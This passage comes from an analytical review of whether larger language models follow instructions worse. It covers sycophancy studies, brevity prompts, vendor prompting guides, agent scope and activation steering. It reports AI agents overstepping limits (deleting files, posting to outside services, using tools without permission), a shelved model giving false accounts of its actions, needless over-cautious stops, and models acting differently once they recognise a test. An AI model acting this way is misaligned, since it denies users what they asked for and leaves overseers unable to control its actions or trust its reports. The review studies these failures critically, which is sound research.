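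- *Targeted* feedback addresses the actual mistake, for example by pointing out that the fractions need a common denominator.
- *Misaligned* feedback addresses a mistake the student didn't make, such as one about multiplication.
- *Generic* feedback is always "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"

A convincing pupil should usually correct the answer after targeted feedback. After misaligned or generic feedback, the pupil should mostly keep it or ask what is wrong with it. The researchers measure this with a *Selective Flip Score*:

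SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

Each F is the share of cases in which the pupil switches to the correct answer after targeted (T), misaligned (M) or generic (G) feedback. A pupil with rates of 80%, 20% and 10% scores 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65. A pupil who switches 90% of the time whatever the teacher says scores 0.

The table shows results for arithmetic problems.

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
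|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 80B, no thinking | 95% | 94% | 93% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95% | 94% | 92% | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The scores are near zero because the pupils nearly always correct themselves, even when the teacher is talking about somebody else's mistake. Neither telling the model to consider whether the feedback fits its reasoning nor having it explain its wrong answer first made much difference. The stronger models gave explanations that fitted the misconception well, but dropped it as soon as the teacher objected.

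Do and colleagues report that more capable models are less selective. But within each family the score hardly changes with size, so the trend comes mostly from the gap between Llama and the other two families. They also measure capability by the flip rate after generic feedback. The formula for the score subtracts this rate, so some of the negative correlation is built in. The larger Llama corrected itself more often than the smaller one after generic feedback (73% against 59%). However, a switch counts only if the new answer is right, so the smaller model may have abandoned its answer just as often and more often switched to another wrong one.

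It isn't clear that these pupils were breaking a rule. The prompt described the model as a student who believed the answer was correct and instructed it to respond as a real student would. It didn't describe the misconception or instruct the model to keep it, and many real students would start to doubt an answer their teacher had just rejected. The instructions for simulating Raphael, the third-grader who couldn't borrow in subtraction, were much clearer.

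The replies don't look much like flattery either. Models playing the student rarely just agreed with the teacher, and most gave a reason for the new answer. In one problem, the student had answered 13 for |x + 1| = −14, and the teacher's misaligned feedback was about splitting up the absolute value. The model replied that an absolute value can never be negative, which is why the equation has no solution. The teacher hadn't mentioned this, so the model had evidently solved the problem again from its own knowledge.

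The score counts only switches from a wrong answer to the right one, so a sycophantic model and a model that can't avoid giving the right answer behave identically. A teacher who insisted on a different *wrong* answer would distinguish them, because the sycophantic model would adopt the teacher's answer and the other would give the correct one.

Training can make the pupils more selective. After training to imitate examples of selective pupils, Qwen3 4B gained 0.56 on the arithmetic score and Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.45. The gains on a set of multiple-choice questions were smaller, at 0.25 and 0.09.

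### Does sycophancy grow with capability?

The idea that sycophancy increases with model size goes back to 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to agree with a user's stated opinions. Pretrained models already had this tendency, and training on human feedback neither increased nor reduced it. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues found that sycophancy also increased with size in Google's PaLM. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy when the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reran one of the Perez tests on them in 2023.

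Those tests covered politics, philosophy and research, where questions often have no correct answer. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 post-trained models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters, on 42,608 factual questions. They asked each question alone, then again with a user suggesting an answer in one of 21 ways, such as "I am very sure that the answer is X". On average, a wrong suggestion overturned about a fifth of the initially correct answers.

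Larger models gave up correct answers less often. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters, with little change after that. But they were no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user suggested another wrong answer.

The most damaging wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. Read literally, it is a request to repeat X. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task, and some of the answers counted as sycophantic arguably follow the instruction as written.

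#### Firm answers can hide deference

The rate of overturned answers can fall as models get larger even if larger models defer no less. Yao and colleagues separate how firmly a model held its answer from how far the user moved it. They measure the first by the *gap*, which is the log-odds of the model's answer over the user's before the user suggests anything, and the second by the *push*, which is the amount by which the suggestion reduces those log-odds. The model can switch to the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

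In a hypothetical example, a large model favours the right answer by 50 to 1, a gap of 3.9 in log-odds. The user's incorrect claim reduces the gap by 3, so the model keeps its answer. A small model favours the right answer by 3 to 1, a gap of 1.1, and a shift of only 1.5 changes its answer. The large model therefore looks more resistant to the user's claim, even though the claim shifted its log-odds twice as far.

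In a factual quiz, a model's knowledge helps it resist a user who is wrong. But when the model plays a pupil who should stay mistaken, that knowledge supports the teacher's correction. A larger model could therefore defend facts better but drop the role more easily, even if it defers to users exactly as much as a smaller one. Yao and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their results can't show whether the tendency to defer grows with size.

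#### The wording of the objection

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) found that larger models are often more sycophantic. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly, then had the user object. Eleven objections were generic, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again.", and six named a particular wrong option. The table shows how often each model gave up its correct answer.

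| Model | Plain objection | Objection naming a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.7% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.6% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.3% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 75.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.4% | 97.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 27.1% | 53.2% |

The evidence for the claim about larger models comes from the plain objections, and even there OLMo 2 shows the opposite trend. When the user names a wrong option, the largest model in each family gives in less than the smallest. This agrees with the results of Seo and colleagues, in whose study users also named an answer.

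The smallest Qwen3 hardly ever changed its answer after a plain objection, but changed it 59% of the time when the user supplied an alternative. A weak model may simply repeat its earlier answer letter when the conversation contains no other to copy, so the low rate after plain objections probably doesn't reflect resistance to pressure. Small models similarly copied the misspelling "prios" because they had no tendency to correct it.

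#### o3 and GPT-4.1

Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, gave six models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, and asked which were genuine. After each answer, the user claimed the opposite. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 18.0% of reviews, compared with 13.0% for GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training.

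Jittham attributes this to a ceiling effect. GPT-4.1 called 92.5% of the reviews genuine from the start, so it had little room to drift further in that direction. Another, simpler reason is that GPT-4.1 had fewer correct answers to lose. The last column below divides each model's losses by its initial accuracy.

| Model | Correct at first | Right to wrong, all reviews | Right to wrong, correct first answers |
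|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.0% | 13.0% | 23% |
| o3 | 73.5% | 18.0% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59.0% | 24.0% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.5% | 14.5% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 51.5% | 27.5% | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62.0% | 19.5% | 31% |

On this measure the two OpenAI models are nearly equal, and the reasoning model gave way less in both other pairs. Even the original 5-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors.

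The published figures are also inconsistent. o3 changed 24.5% of its answers, so if 18.0 points of that went from right to wrong, 6.5 went from wrong to right. Its accuracy should then have fallen to 62.0%, but Jittham reports 66.5%. For DeepSeek V3 the mismatch is 14 points. Separate runs with different first answers might explain some of this, but the study is too unreliable to support a claim about capability in either direction.

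#### Models that read images

Results for vision-language models, which take images as well as text, are mixed. In *Towards a Psychoanalytic Perspective on VLM Behaviour*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked models about objects in photographs and offered only faulty options. They then repeated the question and asked whether it contained a mistake. By their count, sycophancy rose with size in most model families. In Qwen2.5-VL it rose unevenly from 0.2% at 3 billion parameters to 58.4% at 72 billion.

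In most of that 58.4%, the model picked an option and also reported the mistake. The prompt asked it to do both, so this looks at least as much like following instructions as sycophancy. Over the same range, the share of cases where the model accepted the faulty question as sound fell from 93.1% to 16.4%. The larger model was much better at noticing the problem, but Liu and colleagues' scoring counted many of its answers as sycophantic. GPT-4o also scored lower than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, against the general trend.

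*SycoPhantasy* (2026), which had small open models score fantasy characters, found that sycophancy fell steeply as model size increased. The correlation was −0.96, although the reported p-value implies that only six models were tested. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to matter much. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found only a weak link between reasoning length and sycophancy in multimodal models, and the direction of the link varied by model.

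Part of the disagreement may come from treating sycophancy as one thing. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed kinds and found that their outputs were hard to tell apart, but that the model's internal activations distinguished them perfectly from the 14th layer onwards. The three kinds need not change with model size in the same way.

Release dates give a rougher check, since newer models are generally more capable. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 opening messages from people already leaning towards a decision to 102 models from 17 companies. They found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

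### Training matters more than size

The clearest changes in sycophancy come from post-training. Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to a claim in the prompt, and defer more when it comes from a professor than from an unreliable source. But base models mostly keep their answer when a user objects to it in conversation. Every post-trained model they tested changed its answer more often than its base model.

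Preference training can make a model give in to objections much more often, even when the data looks harmless. In Blank and colleagues' test with plain objections, OLMo 3 7B gave up 12.5% of its correct answers before preference training and 31.6% after it. Many of the preferred responses in the training data came from Qwen3 32B, and the rejected ones came from Qwen3 0.6B, which gives in to objections far less often. Almost none of the examples showed a user disputing a fact, and the preferred responses agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones.

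Swapping the labels, so that the small model's responses became the preferred ones, reduced the rate to 0.6%. But the resulting model still gave way 81.7% of the time when the user named a wrong option, and its score on the full set of questions dropped from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because many of its answers were cut off. In another model family, Tülu 3, sycophancy fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during preference training.

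These results suggest that the usual explanation, that people reward flattery and models learn it, is too simple. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences. In the one with the strongest effect, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the one with the weakest effect, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points. The preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right. Heavy training can still turn a slight preference into a strong tendency, as it can with bullet points.

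### Which failures sycophancy can explain

Sycophancy can't explain why a model completes a famous saying in the usual way or corrects "prios" when the prompt asks for an exact copy. Nobody in those prompts wants the familiar version, so u is zero, and base models fail in the same way. Sycophancy also can't explain stray commas, or why a model reasons in lower case after being told to use capitals.

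Some models keep using em dashes after users complain about them. This is evidence against sycophancy as an explanation, since a model trying to please those users would stop. The same is true when models write numbered lists after being asked not to, or give correct answers after being asked for wrong ones. Seeking the approval of past raters could still explain these failures, but that amounts to a habit learned in post-training.

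Most competence leakage doesn't look like sycophancy either. A wish to please the teacher might make Raphael recognise his mistake or learn from the conversation, but few of his lapses were of these kinds. Leakage was also common when the model saw only the teacher's question, with no earlier conversation to give way to.

Sycophancy is most plausible as an explanation when a user wants the model to break a rule set by the deployer, such as a ban on praise, an assigned side in a debate or a forbidden topic. Even then, a highly capable model can follow the rule over the user's request, as GPT-5.4 nearly always did in *IH-Benchmark*.

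*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) measured the effects of a rule and of a user's wishes separately in nine open models. When users asked for reassurance that an unsupported statement was right, the models' agreement rose by about 22 percentage points. An instruction to judge independently lowered it by about 20. The study never put the two requests in the same prompt, so we don't know which the models would follow. Running that combination on several sizes of one model family would test the sycophancy explanation much more directly than another factual quiz.

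## Length and scope: saying and doing more than was asked

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, a study from April 2026, suggests that large models benefit more than small ones from being asked for a short answer. It reports that small models beat large ones on 7.7% of standard benchmark problems, and that asking for brevity raised the large models' accuracy on those problems by 26 percentage points.

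### Long answers to short questions

Thirty-one models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, were tested on 1,485 problems in maths, science, common sense and reading. A problem counted as inverse scaling if the average accuracy of the small models (up to 10 billion parameters) was more than 5 points above that of the large ones (70 billion or more). This happened on 115 problems, while the large models led by more than 5 points on 715.

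Seven models then answered those 115 problems under three kinds of prompt. The first set no length limit. The second, the brief prompt, asked for fewer than 50 words on maths problems, at most ten words on reading questions, and a letter plus one sentence on multiple-choice questions. The third asked for the answer alone.

| Prompt | Small models correct | Large models correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
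| No limit | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

The author thinks large models make mistakes on easy problems because they elaborate more than they need to. Their responses to these problems averaged 202 tokens, compared with 127 for the small models. The author suspects that preference training causes the extra elaboration, because people tend to reward thorough answers and larger models may learn this preference better.

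This is inverse scaling in accuracy, not in compliance. The brief prompt cut the large models' median response by 60%, from 197 tokens to 78, but shortened the small models' by only 15%. The large models were therefore more controllable. They may still have missed the exact limits, since 78 tokens is about 60 words, too many for either the maths or the reading questions.

### Testing only the problems that large models failed

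Suppose a model fails 100 problems under one prompt, and a researcher rewords the prompt in a way unrelated to length. Some of the 100 failures will turn into passes, and accuracy on those problems can only rise because it started at zero. On the rest of the benchmark, some passes will turn into failures, so the overall average may not change. The experiments with Qwen3's thinking mode showed that such switching is common.

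A weakness of the brevity study is that it tested the brief prompt only on 115 problems, which were chosen because large models did badly on them. The gain of 26.3 points amounts to about 30 more correct answers. If the brief prompt lowered the large models' accuracy on the other 1,370 problems by just 2.2 points, that would cancel the gain.

The definition of inverse scaling can also include chance failures. The text gives 11 large models and 10 small ones, but the list of all 31 models has only four with at least 70 billion parameters and 19 with 10 billion or fewer. With four large models, a single failure lowers the group's accuracy to 75%. If 16 of the 19 small models (84%) solve the same problem, it counts as inverse scaling. Even if each large model has a 90% chance of solving a problem, at least one of the four will fail 34% of the time. Chance can't explain everything, though, because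 the average gap on the 115 problems was 28 points, which is larger than a single failure can produce.

The choice of models exaggerates the effect further. The author picked the large models for the retest partly because they tended to overthink, and describes the two-thirds reduction in the gap as an upper bound. Two of the four, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-67B, are also too small to count as large models under the study's definition.

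Answer format may account for much of what remains. On multiple-choice questions, the brief prompt asked for a letter and the unrestricted prompt didn't. The scoring program looked for a letter and marked a response wrong if it found none. A large model could therefore fail under the unrestricted prompt because it gave the right answer in words, then pass under the brief prompt because it gave the letter. This would help explain the results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where the gap fell from 71.4 points to 18.8. With a 71.4-point gap, the large models scored at most 28.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

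The reading questions are a useful comparison because both prompts asked for "Yes" or "No". The brief prompt barely changed the gap on these questions, which was 24.3 points instead of 23.5. The author checked 200 random responses by hand and found that the program had parsed 98.5% of them correctly. But the program's errors would be more common among problems selected because large models failed them.

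The maths problems support the author's explanation best, since the two maths prompts differed mainly in the length they allowed. The large models went from 13.1 points behind to 7.7 points ahead. However, only 13 of the 115 problems were maths problems, so a 7.7-point lead is a difference of one problem. Running all three prompts on the full set of 1,485 problems would show whether large models reason better when they write less.

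### Defaults that change with each generation

Model developers publish guides for programmers on how a new model behaves and which instructions correct unwanted behaviour. All but the last two rows of the table come from Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* and its guides to single models (*Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*, *Prompting Claude Fable 5* and *Prompting Claude Opus 5*). The last two rows come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* and *Using GPT-6*.

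| Model | Length and style by default | Extra work by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | Adds files, abstractions and flexibility that nobody requested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fits length to the apparent complexity of the task | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Fits length to the complexity of the task | Keeps to the request at low and medium effort |
| Claude Fable 5 | Can elaborate too much, especially at high effort | Occasionally takes unrequested actions, such as drafting an email |
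| Claude Opus 5 | Writes longer answers and files than earlier Opus models | Can add steps or change what the task is |
| GPT-5.6 | More concise than GPT-5.5 | Proactive and persistent |
| GPT-6 Astra | Detailed, with lists and tables | Asks more questions; tests small code changes too broadly |

Length doesn't rise steadily as models improve. OpenAI's answers became shorter with GPT-5.6 and more detailed again with GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic's Opus models at first fitted length to the task and later wrote more by default. Because these changes went in both directions over a few months, post-training choices seem a likelier explanation than growing capability, as they did for the sudden disappearance of em dashes.

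A model that gives long answers by default can still follow a request for a short one. Anthropic reports that a short instruction to be concise works on Opus 5, whereas lowering the effort setting reduces its thinking without reliably shortening its answers. When the system prompt is long, Anthropic advises repeating the request near the end. This fits the finding that Qwen3-32B met more constraints when researchers repeated them just before the answer. For Fable 5, Anthropic finds that one brief instruction works as well as a list of every unwanted habit.

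An instruction written for an older model can push a newer one too far if the default behaviour has changed. OpenAI warns that "Be concise", added to restrain an earlier model, can make GPT-5.6's answers too short. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting than its predecessors, so a long warning against bullet points can remove structure that the content needs. Opus 5 checks its work without being told to, and telling it to check makes it check too much. These instructions add to habits the models already have, but a programmer who sees the results may conclude that the new model handles instructions badly.

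Anthropic describes one instruction that a newer model, Fable 5.2, follows less well than other recent Claude models do. Telling those other models to respond directly makes them think less often before answering. In Anthropic's tests, telling Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort or above, so the company recommends lowering the effort setting instead.

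### When following an instruction lowers the score

Sonnet 5 reads prompts more literally than its predecessor, especially at low effort. If a user describes a format for one section, the model won't apply it to the others. In a test that requires the format throughout, this would count as poor compliance, and an older model that guessed the user's intention would score higher. Anthropic advises writing "Apply this formatting to every section".

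Following instructions literally can also lower a model's score on the task itself, as may have happened when GPT-5 followed a rule against using common sense. Anthropic gives the example of code review, where programmers often tell a model to report only serious bugs. Sonnet 5 may follow this instruction more faithfully than earlier models did, finding minor bugs but leaving them out of its report.

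Suppose a program has ten bugs, three of them serious, and two models are told to report only the serious ones. The older model finds seven bugs and reports them all. The newer model finds nine and reports only the three serious ones. *Recall*, the share of all bugs that a model reports, falls from 70% to 30%, even though the newer model found more bugs and followed the instruction better. This explanation is convenient for a company whose new model scores lower on a customer's test, so it needs checking. One way is to ask both models to report every bug. If the explanation is right, the newer model should then have higher recall.

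### What a prompting guide can prove

Prompting guides are most believable when they describe a model's faults. Anthropic has no commercial reason to claim falsely that its models write too much or draft unwanted emails, and it can observe them in far more settings than an outside researcher can. Its claim that a short instruction solves the problem is weaker evidence, because customers want to hear it.

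It is also hard to infer a rate from wording such as "can expand the scope of a task", which might describe one task in five or one in a thousand. Each guide mainly compares a model with its immediate predecessors, and these comparisons don't separate the effect of size from that of training. The guides also concentrate on habits that need correcting, so a model's guide may leave out a habit because customers have got used to it.

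In a sample of OpenAI's own tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut token use by 41% to 66%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* had already recommended shorter prompts that describe the desired outcome and leave the method to the model. But OpenAI's advice on leaner prompts covers repeated instructions, examples and tool descriptions together, so the figures don't show that style constraints in particular hurt the model's performance.

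Nothing in such guides shows that a weaker model would follow the same instruction better.

### Why stronger agents get more chances to overstep

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. When an agent does more than the user asked, the effects can be lasting. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.6, without guidance, might delete files, overwrite shared code or post to outside services.

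It is hard to compare how often weak and strong agents overstep, because a weak agent often fails before it has the chance. In an invented example, 100 tasks each contain a point where an unauthorised shortcut would help. A weak agent reaches that point in 20 tasks and takes the shortcut in 10 of them. A strong agent reaches it in 90 and takes the shortcut in 18. The strong agent oversteps more often overall (18% against 10%) but less often when it has the opportunity (20% against 50%).

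Longer tasks also allow more mistakes. If an agent has a probability p of overstepping at each action, and the actions are independent, then over n actions:

P(at least one overstep) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent with a 0.1% chance of overstepping on each action will overstep at least once in 9.5% of tasks that take 100 actions. If that chance is halved but the tasks take 1,000 actions, the figure rises to 39%. An agent can therefore become less likely to overstep on each action and still overstep in more of its tasks, because people give it longer ones.

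Models can also be too cautious. GPT-6 Astra sometimes stops to ask a question when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on. OpenAI suggests instructing it to act without asking whenever the action is reversible or the context strongly implies permission. OpenAI also warns that repeating "ask first" in instructions to GPT-5.6 can cause needless requests for approval. A fair test of scope has to count unnecessary stops as well as unauthorised actions, because otherwise an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score.

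### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a stronger model because it had become worse at staying within its task. The company had planned to add the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

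The fullest account is *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article that includes an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The unreleased model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at finishing hard tasks without human help. But it was worse than its predecessor at being honest about which actions it had and hadn't taken, and at what OpenAI calls *scope authorization*. It pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

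Here a more capable model complied less with a constraint on its behaviour, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in finding the opposite. The model came right after GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had called its most aligned model and praised for staying within the boundaries of a task.

This comparison covers only one pair of models, and capability may not be the cause. Training that rewards an agent for finishing a task without help also rewards it for not stopping to ask, much as training on maths answers didn't reward Qwen2.5-7B for continuing to follow constraints. OpenAI hasn't said that this happened. It also sells two cheaper models from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Scores for all three on the same scope test would help show whether the problem grew with capability within that generation.

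In November 2026, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). It is one of the strongest models on the market, so OpenAI evidently judged that a very capable model could meet its standard. But GPT-6.2 Astra could meet that standard and still overstep more often than the weaker GPT-6 Astra.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, replayed a test scenario and found that Anthropic's newer Claude models overstepped their limits less often than older ones (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). The newer models also remarked more often that the situation was a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

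### Breaking a limit and misjudging it

An agent can exceed its instructions in at least two ways. It may recognise that a limit covers an action and take the action anyway, or it may wrongly conclude that the limit doesn't apply. The overall rate combines the two:

P(oversteps) = P(judges that the limit doesn't apply) × P(acts, given that judgement) + P(judges that it applies) × P(acts anyway)

Suppose an older agent wrongly decides that a limit doesn't apply in 10% of cases and acts in 90% of those. In the other 90% of cases, it recognises the limit but acts anyway 10% of the time. It therefore oversteps in 9% + 9% = 18% of all cases. A newer agent finds more reasons for an exception and misjudges the limit in 25% of cases, again acting in 90% of them, but it breaks a limit that it recognises only 1% of the time. It oversteps in 22.5% + 0.75%, or about 23%, of all cases. The newer agent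 oversteps more often even though it almost never knowingly disobeys. Clearer wording should help it a great deal, while the older agent also needs training to respect limits that it already understands.

Researchers could separate the two by asking the model, in a fresh conversation, whether the limit covers the action. This resembles the recognition test that distinguished "can't" from "won't" failures in models with trained-in values. If the model recognises the limit when asked but breaks it when working, unclear wording is an unlikely cause. The test isn't conclusive, because a model may recognise a limit when asked about it but overlook it during a long task.

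The reports about GPT-6.1 Astra fit either explanation. An agent that goes ahead without permission may have assumed that the original request gave it permission. The model's dishonesty about its actions makes this less likely, since an agent that believed it had permission would have little reason to hide what it did. But the false reports may have been about unfinished work rather than unauthorised actions. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5 to check each progress claim against its tool results nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. A plain instruction can therefore prevent at least some false reporting.

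In other cases, the user never set a limit and the model acts on a default, as when Fable 5 drafts an email that nobody requested. Anthropic recommends instructing the model to report its findings and stop if the user is only describing a problem. Everyday requests are often ambiguous. When a user asks "Can you suggest some changes?", Claude sometimes only makes suggestions even though the user wanted edits, while OpenAI's sample instruction for GPT-6 Astra is to treat "can you..." as an order to do the work. The same action could therefore be helpful under one company's advice and overstepping under the other's.

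Where a mistake would be expensive, Anthropic doesn't rely on instructions alone. Its suggested prompt for agents that handle money forbids Claude to send a payment, even after a person has approved it, but Anthropic says this text "doesn't enforce anything". If an agent must never send payments, Anthropic advises developers to give it a tool that can request a payment and none that can send one.

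## Do larger models resist being changed by steering or further training?

Anyone who has a model's weights can steer it by changing its activations while it runs, or train it further, as well as prompt it. If larger models fail to follow some instructions because their learned priors are stronger, steering and further training should also be less effective on larger models, because they too have to outweigh the model's default behaviour.

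### How activation steering works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises the list at every layer before it predicts the next token. Activation steering edits the list along the way. A widely used recipe, *contrastive activation addition*, has four steps:

1. Write pairs of texts that differ in one respect. For refusal, both texts might contain the same improper request with two possible replies, and one text picks the refusal while the other picks the helpful reply.
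2. Run the model on each text and record its activations at the last token, layer by layer.
3. Subtract the activations for the helpful reply from those for the refusal, and average the differences over all the pairs. This gives a steering vector d for each layer.
4. Run the model on new questions. At one chosen layer, add a multiple of the vector to the activations h of every token:

h′ = h + αd

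If the list had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for refusals and (1, 2) for helpful replies, the vector would be the difference, (2, −1). Adding it should make refusal more likely, and subtracting it less likely.

The strength α needs careful setting because too little steering hardly changes the behaviour and too much damages the model's output (*Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, 2026). Even well-tuned steering isn't obviously better than prompting. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), no activation steering method beat prompting on the trade-off between intended effect and side effects in either of the two models tested. Prompting also scored higher in the earlier comparison on Gemma-2-9B.

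### A curve through three Llama models

The main evidence that steering weakens with size comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They applied this recipe to Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, steering one layer at a time and recording how much the probability of refusing changed. The largest effect they could get shrank as the models grew, and they summarised it with a curve:

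y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

Here x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the largest effect. The curve gives about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion.

The researchers fitted the curve, which has three adjustable numbers, to only three models. Such a curve can fit almost any three points, so the good fit is weak evidence for its shape, and there was no fourth model to test it on. The curve also fails for small models. At 1 billion parameters it predicts a change in probability of 1.66, but a probability can't change by more than 1. Above 13 billion parameters it is almost flat, so even if it is correct, it doesn't predict that steering will stop working in very large models.

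Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows the layer where it is added. They also found that steering away from refusal worked much better than steering towards it at every size, probably because safety training had already pushed the models close to the maximum refusal rate. A model that refuses 95% of improper requests can increase its refusal rate by only 5 percentage points. If the larger models started nearer the maximum, steering them towards refusal would look weaker even if it changed their log-odds by the same amount.

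### Pushing every model equally hard

A steering strength of 1 can be a larger push in one model than in another. Suppose the steering vector has a length of 10 in two models, but the activations have a length of 50 in the small model and 200 in the large one. The vector is then 20% as long as the activations in the small model and 5% as long in the large one, so the large model will seem to resist steering.

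Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured this ratio in Qwen3 models of several sizes. It ranged from 12% to 27%, with no clear relation to size, so the same coefficient pushed some models more than twice as hard as others. Their correction makes the push a fixed fraction c of the activations' length:

h′ = h + c × ‖h‖ × (d / ‖d‖)

The double bars stand for a vector's length. With c = 0.2, the push is a fifth as long as the activations in every model.

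When Wu and colleagues used raw units and a fixed layer and strength, steering seemed to become *more* effective as Qwen3 grew, the opposite of the trend in Llama 2. This increase disappeared when they corrected any one of the units, the way they measured the effect, or the fixed settings. They didn't rerun the Llama 2 experiment, so they haven't shown that its decline is false. But Ali and colleagues scaled their vectors to the vectors' own average length rather than the activations' length, so their comparison is open to the same objection.

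The choice of layer can also give misleading results. The table shows the share of concepts the researchers could steer reliably, for example by making a model favour "Paris" over "Tokyo". A concept passed if its vector made the target word more likely, the competing word's vector made it less likely, and random vectors did neither.

| Qwen3 base model (billions of parameters) | Same layer and strength for all | Layer and strength chosen on other concepts |
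|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 71% |
| 1.7 | 88% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 79% |
| 8 | 50% | 79% |
| 14 | 25% | 75% |

The two columns use different sets of concepts, so they can't be compared row by row. A researcher who saw only the first column might report that steering becomes much less effective in larger models, but the second column shows little sign of this.

In the better-controlled test, the effect on the log-odds rose by 0.31 with each doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Wu and colleagues interpret this as no detectable trend. The interval allows a moderate rise but only a slight fall, which fits poorly with the stronger-priors explanation, especially since under that explanation the decline should already be visible in base models like these. Steering also worked in all five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The effect was 4.5 in a 70-billion-parameter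 Llama and 22.9 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a difference that has more to do with model family than with size.

This is limited evidence about priors because the prompts were neutral. Nothing in them made "Tokyo" the right answer, so steering had no strong default to overcome.

### Steering against a right answer

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used a harder test, in which each prompt had a correct next word and the vector pushed the model towards a different one. Across five Pythia models, the number of concepts that Billa could steer rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion. The average gain in the target word's probability grew from 1.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

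Both gains are small, and four extra concepts out of 23 could be due to chance. The count also stopped rising between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. But the gains are the opposite of what we would expect if stronger priors made larger models harder to change.

Billa's explanation is that a model can be steered towards a concept only if it already represents that concept in the right form. He applied the model's final output step to each layer's activations and measured how often this produced the correct word. Concepts that scored higher at their best layer, usually a late one, were much easier to steer. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, steering towards a continent raised the target's probability by 77 percentage points, while steering on whether a number was odd or even typically changed it by less than 1. The average best-layer score was also higher in the largest Pythia model than in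 the smallest (11.8% against 5.5%), so the steering vector had stronger representations to act on.

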